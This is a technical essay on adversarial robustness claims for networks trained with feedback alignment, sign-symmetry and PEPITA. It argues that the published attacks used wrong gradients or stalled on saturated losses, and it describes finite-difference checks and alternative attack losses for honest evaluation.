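PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses, computes derivatives by working backwards through the network. Each type of layer has a function called backward, which takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output and returns the derivative with respect to the layer's input. The PyTorch documentation reproduced in the University of Bremen's *Replace the automatic autograd with your own torch.autograd.Function* explains that anyone who writes a custom layer defines this function by hand. PyTorch uses whatever the function returns, both in training and in attacks.

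For an ordinary layer $z = Wh$, let $g_z$ be the incoming derivative. The backward function computes

$$g_h = W^{\top} g_z, \qquad g_W = g_z\,h^{\top}.$$

The layer below receives $g_h$, and the optimiser uses $g_W$ to change the weights. The obvious way to program FA is to leave the formula for $g_W$ alone and replace $W^{\top}$ by $B$ in the formula for $g_h$. Training then works as intended. But an attack library asks PyTorch for the derivative of the loss with respect to the image, so PyTorch runs the same backward functions down to the first layer and returns

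$$\tilde g = B_1\tilde\delta_1 \quad\text{instead of}\quad g = W_1^{\top}\delta_1 ,$$

where $\tilde\delta_1$ is the first layer's error signal as the feedback path computes it. No error message appears, because the program is doing what its author wrote.

The matrix $B_1$ is especially suspect. Training never uses it, because no layer below the first needs an error signal. It exists only because the software gives every layer a feedback matrix. In higher layers, the forward weights come to agree partly with their feedback matrices because the layers below learn through those matrices. Nothing below the first layer learns, so training does not push $W_1$ to align with $B_1$. An FA network may therefore convert even a fairly good first-layer error signal into pixel derivatives through an unrelated random matrix. Under uSF, the first-layer feedback at least has the right signs.

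With DFA, the result depends even more on the programmer. In the PyTorch forum thread *Pass grad_output of the last layer to previous layers*, a user proposes that each layer pass the output error down unchanged, then finds that the error's size does not match that of the layer's input. Programmers can work around this mismatch in several ways, and the signal that reaches the image is not necessarily the derivative of any function.

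BioTorch, the open-source library that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout released with their study, offers all five rules as ready-made layers. One command converts a standard network such as AlexNet to frSF. The package description does not specify which gradient reaches the input. However, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout expect white-box attacks to be less effective because these rules add noise to the gradients. That makes sense only if the attacks use the noisy gradients, so the study strongly suggests that they do. Anyone with the library can confirm or refute this inference with the finite-difference check below.

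### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much damage the substitution can do. It has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units,

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and computes the score $s = 2h_1 + h_2 - 2.1$. It assigns the input to one class if $s$ is positive and to the other if $s$ is negative. At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$ the hidden activities are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is $1 + 1.5 - 2.1 = 0.4$. Suppose that the positive class is correct. The attacker then wants to lower the score.

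Both units are active, so the true gradient of the score is

$$2\cdot(1,-1) + 1\cdot(1,1) = (3,-1).$$

The attacker should decrease $x_1$ and increase $x_2$. Each unit of budget then lowers the score by $3 + 1 = 4$, so the score reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and any larger budget changes the predicted class.

Now let the software use the output feedback $(1, 2)$ in place of the output weights $(2, 1)$. The computed gradient becomes

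$$1\cdot(1,-1) + 2\cdot(1,1) = (3,1).$$

The sign for $x_2$ is wrong, so the attacker decreases both inputs, which leaves $h_1$ at 0.5 and lowers only $h_2$. The score falls by 2 for each unit of budget and reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the network appears twice as robust as it is. With uSF, the output feedback would be $(1,1)$ and the computed gradient $(2,0)$, so the attacker would change only $x_1$ and need a budget of 0.133.

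A wrong first-layer matrix can do worse. The correct matrix and a possible replacement are

$$W_1^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applied to the hidden signal $(1,2)$, this $B_1$ gives $(-1, 3)$. The attacker now increases $x_1$ and decreases $x_2$, which is the exact opposite of the best attack. The score rises by 4 for each unit of budget, and a larger budget only makes the network more confident in the right answer. The results at a budget of 0.15 are:

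| Backward path | Computed gradient | Attacked input | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (3, −1) | (0.85, 0.65) | −0.2 | fooled |
| uSF | (2, 0) | (0.85, 0.5) | −0.05 | fooled |
| Output feedback (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (0.85, 0.35) | 0.1 | seems robust |
| Output feedback and $B_1$ | (−1, 3) | (1.15, 0.35) | 1.0 | seems very robust |

The forward weights are the same in every row, so the network is equally vulnerable in all of them.

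The example generalises. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the score and $\tilde g$ the pseudo-gradient. A step of size $\epsilon$ against the signs of $\tilde g$ lowers the score by about $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g)\cdot g$, while the best step lowers it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The ratio of the two is the attack's efficiency:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g)\cdot g}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The value of $a$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and it equals 1, 0.75, 0.5 and $-1$ in the four rows of the table. If the network is nearly linear over the relevant distance and $a$ is positive, the attacker needs $1/a$ times the budget required with the true gradient. The cosine between weight updates does not determine $a$, because an FGSM step depends only on the sign of each pixel derivative.

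Suppose the signs of $\tilde g$ were independent coin tosses for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and all true derivatives had the same size. The typical size of $a$ would be $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018, and $a$ would be negative for half of the images. If a budget of 0.005 is enough to flip an image, this attack would make it seem that the image needs about 0.28 at best. Real pixel derivatives are neither independent nor equal in size, so the efficiency varies more from image to image. Still, an attack with a budget of 0.1 could barely lower such a network's accuracy. Extra PGD steps do not fix this, because every step uses the same wrong matrix.

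### Akrout's flat curve

Akrout trained LeNet, a small, early convolutional network, once with BP and once with FA on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, then attacked the networks with FGSM, an iterative version of it, and an iterative version with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. The iterative attacks took ten steps, and the budget rose from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. Akrout states explicitly that the adversarial examples for the FA network were generated with FA gradients, and mentions that the transposed forward weights could have been used instead.

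On MNIST the BP network's accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, while the FA network stayed near 97 percent. The grey-image argument already rules out such a score at budgets of 0.5 and above, and at a budget of 1 the exact value follows from a short proof. Take any test image $x$ that the network classifies correctly, and any other test image $x'$ to which it gives a different label. All pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no pixel differs by more than 1 between the two images. The perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ is therefore within the budget, and

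$$x + \delta = x' ,$$

which the network labels differently from $x$. A suitable $x'$ exists for every $x$ as soon as the network uses at least two labels, and a network with 97 percent accuracy on ten digits uses all ten. Hence

$$\mathrm{RA}(1) = 0 .$$

The attacks gave an accuracy of about 97 percent where the correct value is zero. Checking this requires no new experiment and no opinion about feedback alignment, and the same check works for any classifier that does not give every image the same label. Anyone reading a robustness curve should look first at its right-hand end. If accuracy is still high where the budget allows any image to become any other, the attack has failed there, and its results at smaller budgets should not be trusted without an independent check.

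The 97 percent accuracy under FGSM at this budget may have either of two explanations, and neither indicates robustness. If the code clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, every pixel with a positive derivative becomes 1 and every pixel with a negative derivative becomes 0, whatever its original value, so the digit survives only where the derivative is exactly zero. A network could hardly classify such patterns this accurately, so most derivatives may have been zero. Alternatively, the code may have let pixels leave that range, so that the digit remained visible beneath the added pattern. Akrout describes clipping only to within $\epsilon$ of the original pixel, which would permit this.

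Akrout's transfer test is direct evidence against the claim. On MNIST, examples made on the BP network fooled the FA network. These examples stayed within the same budgets, so the FA network has adversarial examples that attacks using its feedback gradients did not find. Examples made with the FA network's gradients fooled neither network, so they are failed attacks and do not support Akrout's second finding, that FA produces examples that do not transfer.

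The CIFAR-10 results are less extreme. The FA network lost accuracy when attacked with its own gradients, though more slowly than the BP network did, and examples made with BP gradients again fooled it. Examples made with FA gradients also fooled the BP network more often as the perturbation budget rose, so the feedback gradients may have carried some information about the true ones on this task. But large perturbations damage a photograph whatever their direction, so the same curves could arise even if the feedback gradients carried very little information. Akrout nevertheless credits FA with "actual robustness" in the abstract.

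### ResNets under white-box and black-box attacks

Two years later Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout compared all five rules with BP on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They ran four white-box attacks on all 10,000 test images, with budgets from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. The accuracy of the FA and DFA networks hardly fell, but on clean images it was already about 20 points or more below that of the BP network. The BP and uSF networks lost accuracy quickly. The frSF and brSF networks held up somewhat better than uSF, and Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attribute this difference to noisier gradients.

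Attacks that used a pseudo-gradient would produce this order. FA and DFA, whose feedback paths are unrelated to the forward weights at the start of training, looked the most robust. uSF, whose feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights but one common magnitude, behaved much like BP. frSF and brSF use random magnitudes, which move them further from the true gradient, and they looked more robust than uSF. But a real effect of the learning rule could also grow with distance from BP, so the order alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

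The black-box attacks are more informative. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran two of them, on only 500 test images because they need many queries. The Square attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's scores. No rule was more robust than BP against it. The FA network thus withstood attacks with complete access to its weights but failed against one that used only its outputs. A white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one, because it can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack. The white-box attacks most likely did worse because they followed the wrong gradient.

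The other black-box attack changes one to five pixels by any amount. FA and the sign-symmetry networks resisted it better than BP, and an inexact gradient cannot explain that, since the attack doesn't use gradients. These networks might really respond differently to changes in isolated pixels, or the search may have failed to find the right pixels. The result is little evidence of how the networks respond to small changes to every pixel.

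One label in this study invites confusion. Its APGD is averaged PGD, which computes the gradient $k$ times and follows the mean:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(x),y).$$

Averaging helps against networks whose outputs or gradients vary randomly from one run to the next. Once training has stopped, an FA network and its feedback path are deterministic, so all $k$ gradients are identical and the attack reduces to ordinary PGD with the same error in the gradient. In most later work, APGD means Auto-PGD, a stronger attack from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The 2021 results do not show that FA withstands Auto-PGD.

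In *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025) report results for ResNet-56, a deeper network of the same kind, and they did use Auto-PGD. They mainly present a method for searching for architectures, but their comparison includes networks trained with a single rule, for which they used code from BioTorch. For the transfer attack, they made adversarial images with FGSM on a different network, taken from RobustBench.

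| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | BP | FA | uSF | frSF | brSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0 | 65.8 | 91.6 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| FGSM, budget 0.35 | 12.5 | 61.7 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 73.4 |
| PGD, budget 0.35 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Auto-PGD, budget 8/255 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Square, budget 8/255 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 53.4 | 55.3 | 46.6 |
| Transfer, budget 8/255 | 44.7 | 25.0 | 51.0 | 46.3 | 44.4 |

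The FA results are inconsistent. PGD with a budget of 0.35 left 63.3 percent of the images correctly classified, but transferred images with a budget of 8/255 left only 25 percent. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 0.35, which is about eleven times larger. The true robust accuracy at 0.35 is therefore at most 25 percent, assuming that the attacks covered comparable images. This means PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 38 percent of the images, even though images made on another network show that such examples exist. The PGD settings alone do not explain this, because the same settings reduced the BP network's accuracy to zero.

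A pseudo-gradient would explain the pattern, although the Auto-PGD result is slightly harder to explain this way. Auto-PGD reduced the FA network's accuracy to 33.6 percent at the small budget, so the gradient it used must have been of some use, unless the attack succeeded by trying 50 steps and keeping the best image. The evidence against the white-box results for FA in both studies is their internal contradictions. Two searches found no published attack that used the true gradient on these networks.

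The table does show that these three sign-symmetry networks have no robustness at the standard budget of 8/255, where Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of each to zero. This result holds even if the attack used an inexact gradient, because an adversarial example counts however the attacker found it.

### Sign-symmetry as a fine-tuning method

In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) used these rules only for the last stage of training. They started with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 image networks that others had trained on ImageNet with BP. They added a new output layer to each and trained all the weights for another 10 or 20 passes through the new data, once with BP and once with each sign-symmetry rule. This design has a clear advantage over training from scratch because the fine-tuned networks share their starting weights and reach similar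 clean accuracies.

The attacks were FGSM and a five-step PGD with a step size of $\epsilon/3$, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. The BP networks lost accuracy sharply, and the BP version of ResNet-18 fell to zero accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Accuracy declined gradually in the sign-symmetry networks. The largest gap between the methods was 71.88 percentage points. frSF gave the most stable results.

Berriche and colleagues then ran the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, which search for adversarial examples using only the network's final decisions. With three architectures, three datasets and three rules, each attack gives 27 comparisons with BP. Under the Boundary attack, the sign-symmetry network was more accurate than the BP network in 12 comparisons, less accurate in 12 and tied in 3. Under HopSkipJump, it was more accurate in 12, less accurate in 9 and tied in 6 (counting differences of 0.05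 points or less as ties). The individual entries are coarse, but a real advantage of 50 points or more should still have been visible. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under HopSkipJump was 15.6 percent with BP, 18.7 percent with uSF and frSF, and 12.5 percent with brSF.

Berriche and colleagues expected the networks to remain as vulnerable as ordinary networks to gradient-free attacks. They attribute the robustness to approximate gradients, which obscure the exact gradients that white-box attacks need. They suggest developing attacks designed for biologically plausible rules, which they say would make the comparison fairer.

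On this reading, the networks have no demonstrated intrinsic robustness, because an attacker who computes the exact gradient removes the benefit of hiding it. Berriche and colleagues call for a tailored attack, but PGD with the transposed forward weights already is one. The few steps of sign-symmetry training they suggest as a corrective for BP networks would not protect against anyone who has the weights.

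Fine-tuning may also change the function in some useful way. In Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's ResNet-56 experiments, the accuracy of sign-symmetry networks fell to zero under longer attacks, which suggests that any such effect is not large. This evidence is indirect because the two studies differ in architecture and pre-training. A direct test would repeat the comparison with the exact gradient.

Berriche and colleagues also tested image retrieval, in which a network converts a query image into a short binary code and returns the stored images with the most similar codes. With VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes and an attack budget of 0.5, they report a mean average precision of about 12 percent for BP and about 40 percent for the sign-symmetry rules. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the attacker can again turn every query into the same grey image. The system would then return the same ranked list for every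 query, and because no single list can suit 100 classes, the precision could reach only a few percent, far below both reported figures.

### Copying the weights and checking the gradient

The remedy is to rebuild the trained network from ordinary layers, separate from its training software. The copy should have the same architecture and include all the forward weights, the biases and the stored averages of any normalisation layers, but not the feedback matrices. When both versions run on the test set in evaluation mode, their scores for each image should agree up to rounding error. Comparing only the accuracies is not enough, because a network with one missing parameter can have nearly the same accuracy.

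PyTorch will now compute derivatives through the transposed forward weights. A finite-difference check confirms this without relying on any backward function. For pixel $i$ it compares the computed derivative of the margin $m$ with

$$\frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number. Both terms need only forward passes, so the feedback matrices cannot affect them. In the two-input example with $h = 0.01$, changing $x_1$ gives scores of 0.43 and 0.37, and changing $x_2$ gives 0.39 and 0.41. The slopes are

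$$\frac{0.43-0.37}{0.02} = 3, \qquad \frac{0.39-0.41}{0.02} = -1 .$$

The pseudo-gradient $(3,1)$ fails on its second component. It would have passed a check of $x_1$ alone, so the test should cover many pixels on several images.

If $h$ is too large, curvature distorts the slope, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. In single precision, a score of about 1 carries a rounding error of roughly $10^{-7}$. With $h = 10^{-5}$, this can produce an error of up to 0.01 in the slope, which is a fifth of a typical derivative of 0.05. Double precision avoids this problem at the same $h$. The two numbers may still differ at a few pixels where the step carries a ReLU unit across its threshold, but a wrong feedback matrix causes large differences at nearly every pixel. The margin is a better quantity to test than the loss, because the loss can be so flat for confidently classified images that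 both numbers come out as zero and seem to match.

A quicker version checks all the pixels at once. The experimenter takes the gradient $\tilde g$ that the software returns and makes two copies of the image, one moved by $h$ along $\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g)$ and one moved by $h$ in the opposite direction. The difference in margin between the copies, divided by $2h$, is the slope, and it equals $\|\tilde g\|_1$ if the gradient is correct. In the example the pseudo-gradient is $(3,1)$, so the slope should be 4, but the measured slope is 2. The check takes two extra forward passes per image, so an experimenter can run it on the whole test set. It can miss errors that cancel, which is a reason to test individual pixels as well.

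Programmers routinely use such numerical checks. Peterson (2026) verifies every hand-written backward formula this way in *Implementing PyTorch autograd backward methods for tensor operations*, and PyTorch has a built-in function for it called gradcheck. The copy must pass the check, but the training version of the network should fail it because FA layers deliberately use a wrong backward formula. If the training version passes, its input gradient was already routed through the forward weights, and the published white-box attacks used the right gradient.

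Hebbian and forward-forward networks can have a similar problem because their code often blocks derivatives between layers, so that each layer learns only from local signals. PyTorch may then return a zero gradient for the image, or no gradient, and a carelessly written attack leaves the image unchanged. Copying the weights into an ordinary network fixes this too.

Once the copy has passed, the experimenter should attack it and the BP network with the same code, budgets and numbers of steps. Reporting the pseudo-gradient attack alongside shows how much of the apparent advantage the wrong gradient caused. Any advantage that remains under the true gradient needs the same further checks as other robustness claims. It could be real, because a different implicit bias can lead to a different function. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* cites 2023 work by Robertson and Koyejo which found that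 FA's implicit bias is qualitatively different from BP's.

### Hidden weights in optical hardware

In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021), Cappelli and colleagues defend a network by making one layer an optical processor whose weights nobody knows, so an attacker cannot copy them. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes the processor as applying a fixed random transformation and concealing both its parameters and its gradients. A follow-up, *ROPUST* (2021), uses such a processor and DFA to fine-tune networks that already have some robustness. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout report that this fine-tuning made the networks more robust.

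DFA suits this hardware because it can send the error to the earlier layers through its own random matrices, whereas BP would have to send it back through the optical layer's unknown weights. DFA therefore makes it possible to train the network without knowing those weights, and their secrecy is supposed to stop the attacker.

This is a different claim from intrinsic robustness, which does not depend on what the attacker knows. The protection may have practical value if attackers never obtain the device, but its strength depends on what they can learn from outside. An attacker could estimate derivatives from the outputs, train a substitute network, or try to reconstruct the hidden transformation. Reconstruction is plausible, since both papers cite earlier work on identifying optical systems from measurements.

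Experiments on another kind of analog hardware suggest that secrecy accounts for much of the apparent robustness. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* describes earlier work that ran ordinary networks on memory crossbars, chips that multiply by weights stored as electrical properties. Attackers unaware of the hardware had much less success than against the same networks on a digital computer. When attackers could include the hardware in their calculations, the gain in robustness shrank significantly. The size of this effect may not carry over to optical hardware, because the physics is different.

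To separate the effect of the learning rule from that of keeping the matrix secret, an experimenter can simulate the optical layer on a computer with a known random matrix, train the other layers with DFA as before, and attack the whole network with its exact gradient. The experimenter should run the same test on a BP-trained network with the same frozen random layer. If the DFA network is no harder to fool than the BP network, the learning rule did not make it more robust. The robustness measured on the hardware would then depend on keeping the matrix secret, or on physical noise that the simulation leaves out.

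## Finding out whether a gradient attack has stalled

An attack can follow the exact gradient of the loss and still fail, because the loss can be almost flat around an image that lies close to the decision boundary. Gradient masking is the term for cases where gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The finite-difference check on the margin does not detect this problem, because it checks only the derivatives of the scores. The attack maximises a loss computed from those scores, and that loss can be almost flat even where the scores are not.

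### How a large margin flattens the loss

Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient with respect to the image as a weighted sum of the gradients of all the scores. The weight is $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for each wrong class $i$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sum equals

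$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If only one wrong class has a noticeable probability, this reduces to

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x m, \qquad 1-p_y = \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} \approx e^{-m}.$$

The attack needs $\nabla_x m$, the direction in which the margin changes fastest. The loss multiplies it by the softmax error $1-p_y$, which shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. (With several wrong classes, the exponent contains the correct score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. For ten classes this differs from $m$ by at most 2.2.)

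The earlier CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 5 and an average absolute derivative of 0.05. Multiplying the last layer by ten raises the margin to 50 without changing any of the network's decisions.

| | $m = 5$ | $m = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average derivative of the margin | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Softmax error $1-p_y$ | $6.7\times10^{-3}$ | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ |
| Average derivative of the cross-entropy | $3.3\times10^{-4}$ | $9.6\times10^{-23}$ |
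| First-order radius | 0.033 | 0.033 |

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the derivatives, so the small derivatives would do no harm in exact arithmetic, but computers round. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) traces the effect in standard software, which computes the softmax denominator as $1 + e^{-m}$ for a margin $m$. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so above a margin of about 16.6 the sum rounds to exactly 1. The probability $p_y$ then equals 1 and the factor $1-p_y$ equals 0. The same happens at a margin of 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format, and at 36.7 in double precision. Switching to double precision therefore fixes the problem at a margin of 20 but not at 50.

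The terms for the wrong classes stay nonzero until the margin reaches about 88, where $e^{-m}$ itself becomes too small to represent, because the software computes them without adding 1. Between 16.6 and 88, a single-precision attack follows $\sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$, which raises the wrong scores without accounting for the correct one. If brightening a pixel raises the correct score by 3 and the runner-up's score by 1, the margin grows by 2, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the rounded gradient contains only the runner-up's 1, so PGD brightens the pixel and moves the image away from the boundary. Above 88, all terms are zero and PGD stays at its random starting point, however many steps it takes.

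The gradient shrinks even faster when squared error is applied to softmax outputs. With one competing class, the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2$, where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, equals $(1-p_y)^2$. Its derivative with respect to the margin $m$ is about $-2e^{-2m}$. At a margin of 50, the derivative's magnitude is $7\times10^{-44}$, below the roughly $10^{-38}$ at which single precision starts to fail.

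Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 0.031, and the attack achieved little because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. The same attack was far more successful after they divided the scores by a constant, which changes no decision. Defensive distillation, an older defence, produces large scores because it trains the network with the scores divided by a constant, the temperature, and then removes the division. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, uses this defence to show how PGD stalls and how a different loss fixes the problem.

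### Losses on the raw scores

The simplest remedy is to skip the softmax. The loss of Carlini and Wagner (2017) is the highest wrong score minus the correct one:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y = -m, \qquad \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CW}} = -\nabla_x m .$$

It contains no exponential, so the average derivative in the example is 0.05 at a margin of 5 and 0.5 at a margin of 50. The signs are the same in both cases, so PGD takes the same steps against both networks.

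This loss still grows and shrinks with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle stall it too. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the ratio unchanged. Higher robust accuracy means a weaker attack. In comparisons on individual models, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher under the Carlini–Wagner loss than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

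Both losses look at only a few classes at a time. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this can weaken an attack, and they keep cross-entropy but rescale the scores for each image:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(T\,z/\Delta,\; y\big), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}.$$

The software treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it differentiates. With $T=1$, an image with a margin of 50 enters the softmax with a margin of 1. If there is one competing class, the softmax error is then about 0.27. The 2025 paper derives a value of $T$ that minimises the worst-case rounding error, and reports stronger attacks than with plain cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Barron and colleagues instead modify the cross-entropy itself, computing the correct-class term as minus the sum of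 the others so that it stays accurate up to a margin of about 88. They designed this version for training, but an attacker could also use it.

All these remedies need the raw scores. If the network's last layer is a softmax, the experimenter has to remove it before attacking, because rounding may already have destroyed the information in the probabilities.

### PEPITA's two forward passes

PEPITA (Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity) is a good case for this check because its robustness results are among the highest of any learning rule, and the attacker used the right gradient. *Error-driven Input Modulation* (Dellaferrera and Kreiman, 2022) introduced PEPITA to train networks without a backward pass.

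The first pass is an ordinary one and ends with the error $e = h_L - t$, the difference between the output and the target. A fixed random matrix $F$ with small entries then projects the error onto the input. On CIFAR-10 it turns ten error values into a faint pattern over 3,072 pixel values. The second pass runs the network on $x + Fe$ and yields slightly different activities $h_l^{\mathrm{err}}$. The changes to the weights are

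$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta W_1 &= (h_1 - h_1^{\mathrm{err}})\,(x+Fe)^{\top},\\
\Delta W_l &= (h_l - h_l^{\mathrm{err}})\,(h_{l-1}^{\mathrm{err}})^{\top} \quad (1<l<L),\\
\Delta W_L &= e\,(h_{L-1}^{\mathrm{err}})^{\top},
\end{aligned}
$$

and the optimiser subtracts them, multiplied by the learning rate. If the network's output already matches the target, $e$ is zero, the two passes agree and no weight changes.

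A first-order expansion shows how this relates to other rules. Since $F$ is small, $h_1^{\mathrm{err}} - h_1 \approx (W_1Fe)\odot\sigma'(z_1)$, and so

$$\Delta W_1 \approx \big[(-W_1F\,e)\odot\sigma'(z_1)\big]\,x^{\top}.$$

In a network with one hidden layer, backpropagation (BP) would use $W_2^{\top}$ in place of $-W_1F$ in this formula. PEPITA thus resembles direct feedback alignment, except that its feedback matrix changes along with the first layer. The approximation can help only if $W_2^{\top}$ and $-W_1F$ align, which would turn the product of the forward matrices away from $F$. Dellaferrera and Kreiman observed this on MNIST, where the angle between that product and $F$ rose from about 90 degrees to about 120 during training. When they set $F$ to zero or replaced the error pattern with random noise, the network learned much less.

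### The results of Tristany Farinha and colleagues

Tristany Farinha and colleagues compared PEPITA with BP on a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and a softmax output. Both rules used squared error, up to 100 passes through the data and 10 percent dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the hidden units at each training step. The attack was PGD with 40 steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, and it computed gradients through the transposed forward weights. The study used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). All figures are means over five random seeds.

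For each setting, they chose the best of 50 learning rates, once by accuracy on clean validation images and once by accuracy on attacked ones. Each table cell gives the accuracy on clean test images followed by the accuracy under PGD, in percent.

| Training images; criterion for the learning rate | Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean; clean accuracy | BP | 98.58 / 2.50 | 90.52 / 1.96 | 57.05 / 0.00 | 27.54 / 0.00 |
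| | PEPITA | 98.16 / 0.056 | 86.46 / 0.00 | 52.15 / 0.00 | 25.88 / 0.00 |
| Clean; attacked accuracy | BP | 94.22 / 92.72 | 44 / 23 | 10.00 / 9.98 | 9.08 / 0.33 |
| | PEPITA | 97.69 / 97.56 | 80.65 / 80.48 | 41.82 / 41.73 | 17.10 / 16.76 |
| With PGD examples; clean accuracy | BP | 98.73 / 89.93 | 85.16 / 67.42 | 35.83 / 8.58 | 12.45 / 2.11 |
| | PEPITA | 98.18 / 97.30 | 83.73 / 83.19 | 45.12 / 44.94 | 22.30 / 2.9 |
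| With FGSM examples; clean accuracy | BP | 98.93 / 86.25 | 84.90 / 57.95 | 51.56 / 0.05 | 26.59 / 1.19 |
| | PEPITA | 98.00 / 97.81 | 80.70 / 80.27 | 41.22 / 41.00 | 17.89 / 17.53 |

With the learning rate chosen in the usual way, PEPITA gave no protection. On MNIST, its networks had 0.056 percent accuracy under attack, and the BP networks had 2.5 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training* (Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues, 2023), stated that neither rule was robust in this setting but reported only the clean accuracies, so readers could not see how far accuracy fell under attack.

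The claim of intrinsic robustness is based on networks trained with the learning rate that did best under attack. Among these networks, those trained with PEPITA lost almost no accuracy under PGD on any dataset, while BP worked only on MNIST. The BP networks on CIFAR-10 had not learned at all. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10 percent with or without an attack.

The study reports a second advantage for PEPITA when the networks are trained adversarially. The comparison was between the most robust PEPITA and BP networks near each of 13 levels of clean accuracy on MNIST. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 0.26 points for PEPITA and 8.05 points for BP. Training the BP network for twice as long made almost no difference.

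Tristany Farinha and colleagues attribute all this to PEPITA's separate feedback pathway, in line with their argument about the error signal that BP shares with gradient attacks. They suggest testing the idea by adding noise to BP's updates until they resemble PEPITA's. However, their first result counts against this explanation, because the PEPITA networks that scored 0.056 percent learned through the same kind of feedback pathway as those that scored 97.56 percent. On MNIST, the stated difference between the two groups is the learning rate.

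### Reasons to suspect that the attack stalled

On MNIST, raising PEPITA's learning rate from 0.255 to 0.378 took the accuracy under attack from almost nothing to almost everything, while clean accuracy fell by half a point. BP shows the same jump. At a learning rate of 0.123 it kept 2.5 percent and at 0.378 it kept 92.72 percent, more than the 89.93 percent that BP reached with adversarial training. If these were true robust accuracies, anyone could have replaced adversarial training on MNIST with a higher learning rate and ordinary BP. A higher learning rate also makes each change to the last layer larger, which can push the scores up and saturate the softmax. (The value 0.378 lies outside the range of 0.001 to 0.3 that the paper gives for its search.)

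The gap between clean and attacked accuracy is also too small to believe. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.09 points, or about nine of the 10,000 test images, although the attacker may change every pixel value by 0.3. The best model in Bunzel's account loses 18 points at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget. With FGSM training, PEPITA's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.22 percent both on clean images and under FGSM. A zero gradient would produce this result, because FGSM would then return the original image. But the spread between seeds differs slightly between clean and attacked accuracy (2.01 and 2.22 points), so the attack must have changed at least a few decisions.

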